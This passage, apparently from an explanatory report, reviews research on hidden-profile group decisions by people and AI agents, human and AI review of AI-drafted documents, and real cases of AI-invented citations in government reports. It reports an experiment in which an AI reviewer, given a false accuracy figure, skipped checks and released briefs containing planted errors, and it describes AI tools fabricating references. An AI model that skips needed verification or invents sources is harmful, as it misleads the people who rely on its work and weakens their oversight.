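People recovered more of the gap, but discussion helped both about equally, by 26.0 percentage points for people and 22.5 for the agents. Most of the difference in the last column is because GPT-4.1 had a larger gap to close. It was better than people at using the full set of facts and worse at guessing without it. If people had gained only 22.5 points, they would still have recovered 47 per cent of their gap.

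The comparison also covers only three tasks, 24 human groups and one model from 2025. It is decent evidence that both people and models leave useful facts unmentioned, but weak evidence about which does so more.

### How 15 models did on the full benchmark

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Three are the ones above, five come from earlier studies of people, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. Li and colleagues kept one of these 57 only if GPT-4.1 got it right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with split facts. This guarantees a large gap between the two conditions for GPT-4.1, but not for other models.

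Across 15 models, agents scored an average of 30.1 per cent after discussing split information, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1 per cent, and GPT-5-Nano did not improve. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone weren't reliably better in teams. All the named models are from 2025, so current ones may do better, but high scores on individual tasks would not be enough to show this.

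The first lesson for the council is to avoid splitting the information. If one model can read the law, the budget and the list of buildings, giving it all three is probably better than giving three agents one document each and relying on them to share what matters.

Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 23.3 per cent after 15 and 13.3 per cent after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the figures are uncertain enough that the final drop could be due to chance.

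Larger teams also did worse, although part of the reason is that they had a harder job.

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Each additional agent brings another fact that the team needs. If every agent has an 80 per cent chance of revealing its fact, the team learns all the facts 51 per cent of the time with three agents but only 21 per cent with seven. A reviewer who reads the same school report as the others doesn't add a fact that the team could miss, so these results are a poor guide to how many reviewers the council should use.

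Making each agent's first message include all its facts greatly improved scores, to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 98.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash on 18 tasks. The models could therefore use the missing facts but had failed to bring them up. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything helped less, raising their score on the original three tasks only to 46.7 per cent.

A milder method, which Li and colleagues call Exchange-then-Decide, also worked well. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading answer may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

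| Model | Ordinary discussion, larger set of tasks | Ordinary discussion, 18 tasks | Exchange-then-Decide, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55.0% | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 39.4% | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The improvement looks dramatic partly because the 18-task baseline is so low. Fifteen of those tasks were a random sample, which shouldn't be so much harder than the rest. Measured against the larger set (the 58 four-agent tasks for GPT-4.1 and the full benchmark for the other two), the method still gains about 18 to 48 points, which is a lot for such a simple change.

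Babu and colleagues use a controller that decides what kind of message the team needs next and which agent should write it. One of its signals is a score for premature consensus. Early in a discussion, if the average belief in the leading answer is above 70 per cent and the latest message has an evidence rating below 0.3, the score is

belief × (1 − evidence rating).

For example, if the average belief in October is 80 per cent and the latest message is rated 0.1 for new evidence, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The controller can then ask the agent that disagrees most to argue against October, or ask the agent that has written least for a new fact. Babu and colleagues tested 12 models and report that this approach led to better decisions than fixed or unstructured discussion.

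### When nobody holds the missing fact

In every hidden profile, the group has all the facts it needs between its members, but a group with a shared error may not. Suppose one officer has read that inspectors begin work in April, another knows that the neighbouring council has set a deadline of March, and a third has seen the April date in an old email. Each clue alone looks like a mistake, but together they give the officers good reason to doubt the October date. A better discussion could solve this hidden profile.

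Now suppose all the officers got October from the same outdated guidance. Under Exchange-then-Decide, they would share facts that all support October, and the requested objection might be about the builders instead. Babu and colleagues' controller would find the agent that disagrees most, but that agent might be only slightly less sure of October than the others.

AI reviewers that read the same draft, with no other sources, have little hidden information to exchange. They may differ in what they learned in training or noticed in the text, but no one has deliberately given each a different clue. HiddenBench therefore probably applies more to agents that search different sources than to several models that check one report from memory.

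The closest human comparison is a panel that meets to discuss papers or grant applications. Its members read the same document but bring different expertise. None of the experiments in this section tested such a panel, so they don't show whether its discussion would find more errors than its members' separate reviews. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a document, recording what each member finds before the meeting, and then counting the findings the panel adds, keeps or drops. They would need to include dropped findings because the panel might talk a member out of a correct objection.

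### Which comparisons have evidence on both sides

The table shows which possible influences on a group's decisions have direct evidence in the experiments discussed so far.

| Influence | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Yes | Yes |
| Willingness to dissent | Yes | Yes |
| Variety of background | Indirect | Yes, for separate reviews |
| Private commitment | No | No |
| Accountability | No | No |
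| Fatigue | No | No |

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members for one candidate and one member for another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of them, and the lone member's candidate never won. The agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates were similarly most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. These similar outcomes may have different causes. A person may conform to avoid an argument, while a model may treat three earlier messages as evidence.

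**Willingness to dissent.** *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that human groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion, though they also had more emotional conflict. The effect varied widely between AI models. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent. The same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. The Gemini agents were already sharing facts well, so an agent that objected regardless of the evidence probably disrupted the discussion. A council would need to test whether an appointed dissenter improves accuracy with the model it uses.

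*Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, gives only indirect evidence on whether varied backgrounds help groups, because it tested familiarity rather than background. Groups of strangers were best at identifying a suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other were best when each person had unique clues. Using different AI models helped in the planted-error tests, but those models reviewed the papers separately, without discussing them.

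**Private commitment.** People and agents in HiddenBench both voted before their discussion, but no one compared these groups with others that skipped the first vote. The vote may also matter less to an agent than to a person, who remembers it and may want to defend it. The published prompts give agents the facts and the earlier messages, but don't appear to include their own first vote.

Nobody in these experiments had to answer for a bad decision later, as a planning officer might, although they were offered rewards. People in HiddenBench earned one dollar for a right final answer and another if the whole group was right. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* suggests that rewards can make people's group decisions worse, and the payoffs promised by Wynn and colleagues didn't significantly reduce harmful changes of answer among AI agents. Rewarding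 agreement may be especially risky when the group starts with the wrong answer.

The human discussions in the recent experiments lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, too short to show how fatigue affects people in the third hour of a meeting. Models don't get tired in that sense, but they can do worse as the text gets longer, as they did in Laban and colleagues' editing tests. In a long review, the human and AI effects may look similar but have nothing else in common.

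### AI facilitators in human groups

A model can help run a committee's discussion instead of replacing the committee. Two large experiments tested this with hidden profiles. In both, the facilitator had no information about the options, so it could help the group only by drawing out or organising what the members knew.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 five-person groups choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw one message asking everyone to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a human or GPT-4o. GPT-4o messaged its group every 90 seconds, tracked the pros and cons, and often asked quiet members to speak.

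Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 per cent of unaided ones. But the decisions didn't improve. Groups chose the best city in 23 per cent of cases with GPT-4o, 30 per cent with a human facilitator and 31 per cent without help, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

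The groups had trouble weighing the facts as well as sharing them. If the unaided groups had scored each city by counting the good points they mentioned and subtracting the bad ones, 60 per cent would have chosen the best city, twice as many as did. Among the groups with GPT-4o, 63 per cent would have done so. The groups' choices were also more strongly related to the score of the city that looked best at first than to that of the best city. In HiddenBench, by contrast, AI agents nearly always chose correctly once every fact was in the conversation.

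*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with GPT-5. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people each chose one of three candidates for a faculty job. After each new message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if the highest rating was above 70 out of 100.

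| | All three members chose the right candidate | Unshared facts about that candidate mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) | 2.3 |

Private messages improved decisions without a clear increase in unshared facts, so GPT-5 may have helped people use the facts they already had. But success required all three members to agree, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous, so some groups may have gained a third vote for the right candidate without learning anything new. Participants also preferred messages sent to the whole group, and some who got private messages disliked not seeing what the others had received.

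Several differences between the two experiments might explain why one facilitator improved decisions and the other didn't. They used different models, group sizes and measures of success, and only GPT-5 was told to argue against a consensus. The starting opinions also differed. Every member's information favoured the same wrong city in Alsobay and colleagues' task, while each member's information favoured a different candidate in Córdova and colleagues' task, so in most of the latter groups one person probably began with the right choice. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from splitting the initial preferences between two wrong candidates, but in their study no member's information favoured the right one.

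A committee whose officers all believe the law starts in October is closer to Alsobay and colleagues' groups, but worse off in one respect, because those groups had the facts they needed. A facilitator could help if a quiet officer has seen the April date. If no one has, the facilitator would need to ask where the October date came from and have someone check it, which neither experiment tested.

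## People checking AI drafts, alone and one after another

People often review an AI-drafted report one at a time, without meeting to discuss it. An officer reads it, corrects what looks wrong, signs it and passes it to a colleague, who does the same. Each of them has to decide how much to trust the draft.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, often to save mental effort. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake it can cause. In an error of commission, a person accepts something wrong from the system, such as the school report's 12 per cent growth. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem that the system missed, such as the 60 empty places that the report leaves out. People can also reject good output because a machine produced it, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

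Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that AI capabilities are growing quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. This fairly describes the research on people who check AI drafts, where most of the human studies are small and nearly all come from medicine.

A reviewer who checks a draft lightly isn't necessarily biased, because checking takes time and some drafts are good enough to need little checking. To tell whether a reviewer trusts a draft too much, we have to know how much checking it needed.

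### When checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, answers this with a model borrowed from the theory of search. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. If there is one, the chance of finding it in *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With *k* = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63 per cent of errors and ten minutes finds 86 per cent.

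Three more quantities determine whether to check at all. *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, *R* is the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it, and *c* is the time an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it. At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about *q*/*k* of finding an error, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking therefore pays only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* is greater than 1, or

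*q* > *k* / (*c* − *R*).

Suppose an error in the school report takes five minutes to find (*k* = 5), ten minutes to repair (*R* = 10) and ten hours to sort out after publication (*c* = 600). The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. If the drafting model makes an error in fewer than about one report in 118, the officer should spend the time on something else.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *k* × ln(*q* / threshold).

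| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Reports released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

The last column shows that an officer who follows this rule releases the same share of faulty reports whether the model gets 30 per cent of drafts wrong or 2 per cent. A better model saves checking time, but the released reports don't get more accurate until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

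The council also has to find out what *q* is. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.85 per cent, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no error in any of them.

The formula assumes that anyone who searches long enough will find the error. This is reasonable for a transposed digit, but not for a false premise the officer also believes. In that case, *k* is effectively infinite until the officer looks up the fact.

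### Why over-trust makes review faster and worse

Suppose the model gets 10 per cent of its drafts wrong, but the officer believes the figure is 1 per cent. The officer then checks each report for about 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5 per cent of reports go out with an error instead of 0.85 per cent. The office saves about 12 minutes of working time per report. But the extra errors later take up an average of 46 minutes per report, so the council loses a net 34 minutes or so per report.

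More generally, if the officer believes the error rate is 1/*m* of its true value and still does some checking, *m* times as many errors escape and the average loss is *k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per report. Lijo shows that over-trust never lengthens the check or reduces escaped errors, however the chance of finding an error depends on checking time.

Overestimating the error rate does much less harm. An officer who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes per report. But the model leaves out false alarms, and excessive checking could do considerably more harm if a suspicious officer starts changing sentences that were right.

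An office that times its reviews but doesn't count the errors that reviewers miss will see only the 12 minutes saved. Lijo finds a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without GPT-4 were right 84.5 per cent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60.0 per cent of the time. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

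These consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked less carefully because they thought little was at stake. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations. AI help doesn't always make people faster and less accurate. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher for their reasoning.

### AI reviewers given the wrong error rate

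Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs drafted by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies. The drafter made no errors in 140 briefs, so Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them.

The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures would count as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of the drafts are wrong.

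In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts (30 per cent) contained an error. Some reviewers knew the true rate, while others thought it was 3 per cent.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Change in lookups per draft | Briefs released with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | — | 0 of 40 |
| 3% | 7.2 fewer | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified | 7.0 fewer | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

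With the false rate, the reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts. By the prompt's figures, it saved about 21 minutes per draft but caused 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes of later work.

All 20 times the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so errors escaped only because it looked up fewer lines. The warning barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3 per cent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

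Skipping the check was the right answer to the question Lijo posed, so the result is less damning than it sounds. If 3 per cent of drafts contain an error, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes per draft, while a full check takes 27. The experiment mostly shows that this model weighs the time lost against the time spent even when one of the numbers it is given is false. A council that writes "the drafting model is 97 per cent accurate" into its review instructions could also cause needed checks to be skipped, particularly if the figure comes from easier documents.

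The reviewer also departed from the search model by checking either everything or nothing in 96 per cent of the reviews where it knew the true error rate. The costs in the prompt may explain this too, since they make it natural to compare a full check with none. A person given no costs may behave differently.

### What doctors catch in AI drafts

In medicine, people already check AI drafts every day. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians corrected them before sending. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

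This high failure rate doesn't by itself show that the physicians trusted the AI, because they might have read a colleague's draft just as quickly. People may also be readier to use drafts in a simulation than at work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises three pilots in working hospital systems in which staff at first used only 12 to 20 per cent of the AI drafts.

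In one simulation that Hu and colleagues include, about 7 per cent of GPT-4's draft replies to cancer patients risked severe harm or death. Careful checking, however, uses up some of the time the drafts were meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient messaging system, which found that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can give physicians more editing to do.

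Whether a doctor catches an error depends heavily on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint on a trial at a children's emergency department. The researchers compared 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model with 59 that staff assembled from templates. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Clinicians corrected |
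|---|---|---|
| Addition that the records didn't support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. One plausible explanation is that a doctor who has just treated a child notices a statement about something that never happened, but misses a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term. The false growth rate in the school report resembles the second kind of error, because readers expect a growth rate in that sentence and 12 per cent looks plausible.

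The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate among them could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

The trial also shows that the number of edits is a poor measure of checking. Participants changed more than four fifths of the drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in place. A lack of edits is hard to interpret too. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. They left 143 of 960 notes, or 15 per cent, completely unedited. Those notes may have needed no changes, because when physicians rated 356 drafts, they had no concerns about 68 per cent of them.

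The physicians found omissions, the most common problem, in 18 per cent of the rated drafts and invented statements in 11.5 per cent. In 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, they rated at least one error as a serious risk if nobody corrected it. Taylor and colleagues didn't count the errors left after sign-off. They also relied on the physicians' own ratings, which would miss an omission if the physician had forgotten that part of the conversation too.

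Doctors can even remove useful material from a draft. In a South Korean study reported by JUCM, six emergency physicians produced notes for 50 cases with and without a language model. Their notes scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness without the model and 4.23 with it, but the model's unedited drafts scored 4.34. The physicians may have been right to cut some material, since a longer note isn't always better. A council that wants to know what its reviewers contribute should still compare the draft with the signed version and look for losses as well as corrections.

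### Polish and labels

A well-written draft can make a reviewer less critical. The software company Atlassian tested this by having 903 office workers evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It included a self-help website but no plan to get employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of the number of requests.

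Some participants read a rough version, and others read one that AI had polished. Those who read the polished version were 22 per cent less likely to report the first flaw and 15 per cent less likely to report the second. Atlassian gives only these relative differences, so the first could be a fall from 50 to 39 per cent or from 10 to 7.8 per cent. A language model classified the participants' written answers, which adds some uncertainty.

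In Lijo's model, over-trust makes a reviewer faster, but the readers of the polished proposal spent 62 per cent more time on it and read it 31 per cent more slowly, so they evidently didn't miss the flaws by skimming. Perhaps the business language was harder to read, or the finished look led them to judge the wording instead of the plan. Either way, a long review time doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has questioned the premises.

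A third group read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. This almost removed the effect, and the share of participants who considered the proposal highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 per cent. Because the label and the request came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The council could easily add both to a draft. However, Atlassian tested a gap that readers could find by thinking about the plan, and an officer who doesn't know that the town grew by 2 per cent won't learn it from a label.

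Labelling a draft as AI-written may do less to make people edit it thoroughly. Hazra and colleagues asked researchers to edit abstracts (short summaries of scientific papers) for submission to an imaginary conference. When not told the source, the researchers edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones and found them more readable. Telling researchers the source narrowed the gap in editing, but mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less, not because they edited the AI-written ones much more. The experiment measured how much people edited and whether other researchers accepted the result, so fewer edits could mean that the abstract needed less work.

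### When a second person checks

Suppose two officers check the report one after the other, with the same costs and the same chance of finding an error per minute. Lijo's model implies that if the second believes the first checked for the best amount of time, the second has no reason to check.

This follows from the table of checking times. After the first officer's check, 0.85 per cent of reports still contain an error, whatever the original rate was. That is also the threshold below which checking isn't worth the time, so the second officer's best checking time is *k* × ln(1), or zero. The first officer stopped when another minute was no longer worth the cost, and a minute of the second officer's time costs just as much.

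The result is exact only if the second officer can't see whether the first found anything. If the first officer found and repaired an error, the report has no errors left, because the model allows only one per draft. If the first found nothing, the chance of a remaining error is slightly above the threshold. With an original error rate of 10 per cent, that chance is about 0.93 per cent, and the second officer should check for half a minute.

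The second officer usually has to guess what the first one did. The first may skim the report because a colleague will check it next, and the second may skim it because a colleague has already checked it. If both skim, 10 per cent of reports go out with an error, about 12 times as many as both officers expect. The average loss is 60 minutes per report, compared with about 18 if one of them had checked properly.

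A second check makes more sense if the two officers can recognise different errors. Suppose a fifth of the errors are false premises that the first officer also believes. After that officer's 12-minute check, about 2.7 per cent of reports still contain an error, more than three times the threshold. A second officer who could recognise these premises as false should spend about six minutes checking. One who believes the same premises still has no reason to check, because the share of reports with errors this officer could find is already below the threshold.

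The best evidence on successive human checks comes from medical dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. These figures, from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), are the share of notes with at least one such error, and the reduction combines the effects of two very different reviews.

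Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016, before language models could draft such documents. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors | Omitted words as a share of all errors |
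|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 | 34.7% |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 | 37.7% |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 | 40.5% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91 per cent, and the physicians reduced the remainder by 49 per cent. A hospital that keeps the physician's signature but drops the transcriptionist therefore can't expect to reach 7.8 per cent. If physicians had reduced the original 468 errors by 49 per cent, about 240 would have remained instead of 21. They would probably have done better, because the original text contained many obvious mistakes, such as "cereal" for "serial".

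For the same reason, the lower percentage doesn't prove that the physicians relied on the transcriptionists, who had left them the harder errors. But some physicians do seem to have barely looked. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous mark for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, which could be found with almost no searching, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

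Other errors were much harder to see. One physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The sentence still reads well, as do most sentences from a language model. The modest rise in the share of errors that were omitted words suggests that two rounds of human review leave behind proportionally more omissions.

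Zhou and colleagues measured departures from what the physician had said. If a physician dictated a wrong dose believing it was right, an accurate transcript would generally count as correct. Their results therefore show how well people catch transcription errors, but provide little evidence about false beliefs that the reviewer shares.

None of these studies varied what one human checker knew about another, so they can't show how much less carefully people check when someone else is also checking. Researchers could give officers the same draft with the same planted errors, telling some that a colleague has already checked it, some that a colleague will check it next, and some that nobody else will. Comparing how many errors each group finds would measure how much officers rely on a colleague's check. Recording what each person looked up would also show whether those who found fewer errors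 had searched less, as Lijo's AI reviewers did.

### What a signature covers

The medical studies suggest that a signature is better evidence for some statements than for others. If an officer signs model-drafted minutes of a meeting they attended, the signature is reasonable evidence that the minutes don't invent a decision, but much weaker evidence that they include every important objection or that a plausible figure is right. For a statement outside the officer's own experience, such as the town's growth rate or the start date of the access law, the signature adds little unless the officer looked it up.

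One signature for the whole report hides these differences. The council could ask each reviewer to sign for particular statements and say how they checked them. One officer might sign for the law's start date and another for the pupil forecast, including the growth rate it depends on. The last person to sign could then see which important statements have no name beside them and still need checking, instead of assuming that an earlier signature covers everything.

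Lijo's formula gives another reason to assign responsibility clearly. The loss from an error, *c*, falls on the council, but the officer who decides how long to check may bear only part of it. If an error loses the council 600 minutes and the officer 60, the officer's own threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10 per cent, so an officer who considered only their own time wouldn't check unless the model got more than one draft in ten wrong.

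Sharing responsibility can have the same effect, though a milder one. If two officers with the same figures each expect to bear half of the 600 minutes, their threshold is 5/(300 − 10), or 1.7 per cent. The first checks until 1.7 per cent of reports still contain an error, and the second then has no reason to continue. Together they release twice as many faulty reports as one officer who answers for all 600 minutes. Professional pride also motivates real officers to check, and harsh penalties might lead them to hide mistakes or make needless corrections, so this supports clear responsibility more than punishment.

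Making errors easier to find also helps. If the drafter puts a link to the relevant page of the census or the law beside every important figure, and this reduces *k* from five minutes to one, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.17 per cent. With a model that gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong, the officer's best checking time drops from 12 minutes to four, and a fifth as many errors escape. The officer still has to open the link, because a model can cite a real source for a figure that isn't in it.

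## Checking the draft against outside evidence and judging it done

An officer who checks the school report's 12 per cent growth figure against the census table can correct it without having suspected it was wrong. The table gives 2 per cent, regardless of what the drafting model learned in training or what the officer has read in the newspaper. A reviewer working from memory has to doubt the figure first, and nobody does when everyone shares the error.

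In the earlier example of a draft with 100 errors, ten of them invisible to every reviewer, a fourth reviewer reduces the errors left from 13.3 to 11.1. If an officer instead checks every statement against a source and finds 80 per cent of the remaining errors, 2.7 are left. The 80 per cent is an invented figure, but the officer might find some of the ten shared errors, which no reviewer can see.

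### Documents released with invented sources

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). iAfrica reports on a letter from a civil rights group which said that at least six of the draft's 67 sources didn't exist. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* lists one of the six, a supposed article on AI law in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. Some of the false references named real journals, so a reader who recognised the journal had no reason to suspect the reference.

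The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. ITWeb's *MPs question minister’s handling of revised AI policy* reports that he later told Parliament that there had been no red flags at any stage and that nobody had verified each reference. His department learned of the false references from the press, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*. An internal investigation was still under way when he spoke, so it isn't clear how many people had read the reference list or what they had checked.

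A small spot check would probably have been enough. Opening ten of the 67 references at random would have given a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six, and opening 20 would have raised it to 89 per cent. At three minutes each, checking 20 would take an hour. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that in September Malatsi was promising a new draft by the following March.

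A clean spot check proves much less. If only one of the 67 references had been false, opening 20 would have found it just 30 per cent of the time.

The false references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government were introduced after the analysis was complete. The final report, delivered in July 2025, examined a welfare compliance system for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that, just before issuing the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to complete and format the citations and to shorten a court case summary. The staff had given the tools the full source list, and they then reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but not all.

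Deloitte (2025) acknowledged in a letter of apology six weeks later that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is unclear from the two letters whether the staff reviewed the citations poorly or hardly at all.

A welfare academic noticed the errors in Deloitte's report, and a journalist asked the department about them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released the correspondence. One book that didn't exist was cited on five pages. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article. The journalist objected that Deloitte had used this article to support software design principles, when it argued against excessive welfare conditions. Someone who checked only that the journal, volume and author existed would have accepted that reference.

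Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version in October. The department replaced that version in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). It doesn't specify the corrections, but the version published after the full review evidently still needed some.

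Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. That could be true, since much of the work was an analysis of computer code. But replacing a false reference with a real one doesn't test the claim it is attached to. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* quotes one inference from the corrections, that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". South Africa faces the same risk, because its new expert panel must recommend credible sources to replace the fictitious ones, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. People who search for support for a claim will often find some, even if the claim is false. It is safer to remove the claim and research the question again.

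The audit in *The Lancet* suggests that journals have the same weakness, since every fabricated reference it counted was in a published paper. Nobody knows what the reviewers of each paper checked.

### A procedure for checking the draft

The following steps put the most consequential claims first, so that an officer who runs out of time has at least checked those.

1. List the claims on which most of the text depends. For each important statement, ask what else would have to change if it were false. In the report on the access law, seven statements depend on the start date of 1 October, while only one depends on the length of the training course. The start date therefore goes to the top of the list.

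2. Turn each listed claim into a question, and have someone answer it without seeing the draft. An officer who receives the question "When does the access law start, and where does the law say so?" has to find the law. An officer who is asked "Is 1 October right?" may simply agree. An AI model can do this step if it searches for the answer and returns the passage it found. If it answers from memory, it may repeat the drafter's mistake.

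3. Open the sources that the draft cites. For each one, check that it exists, that it supports the sentence, and that it isn't merely repeating another source. For example, the school report might cite the council's parent survey as evidence of demand for a new school. The survey exists, but it asked only about school meals.

4. Rerun the calculations with the figures that have passed the earlier checks. If the draft budgets £420,000 for ramps at 12 buildings, at £40,000 each, the correct total is £480,000. Checking the inputs first matters because a program can reproduce a pupil forecast perfectly from a growth rate of 12 per cent.

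5. Ask what is missing, using a list that someone wrote before reading the draft. An officer might write down that a decision about a new school requires the number of pupils, the spare places in existing schools, a site and a budget. The draft contains nothing about spare places, which leads the officer to the 60 empty ones.

6. Record the evidence for each claim. An entry could read: "Law starts 1 April 2027. Section 2 of the law, read on 3 March. Draft corrected, seven dependent statements rechecked." A later reviser can then see why the date changed and won't restore October to make the timetable consistent.

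The second step is the most effective against a shared false premise. The other reviewers all read "October" before they thought about the date, while an officer who never saw the draft starts from the question. The officer may still believe that the law starts in October, but must provide a passage from the law, which gives the date as April.

A full check like this takes much longer than rereading the draft. The earlier calculation of checking time justifies it for claims where an error would have serious consequences, such as the start date, but not for every minor detail. No experiment discussed here has tested all the steps together.

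### A large trial with search and code

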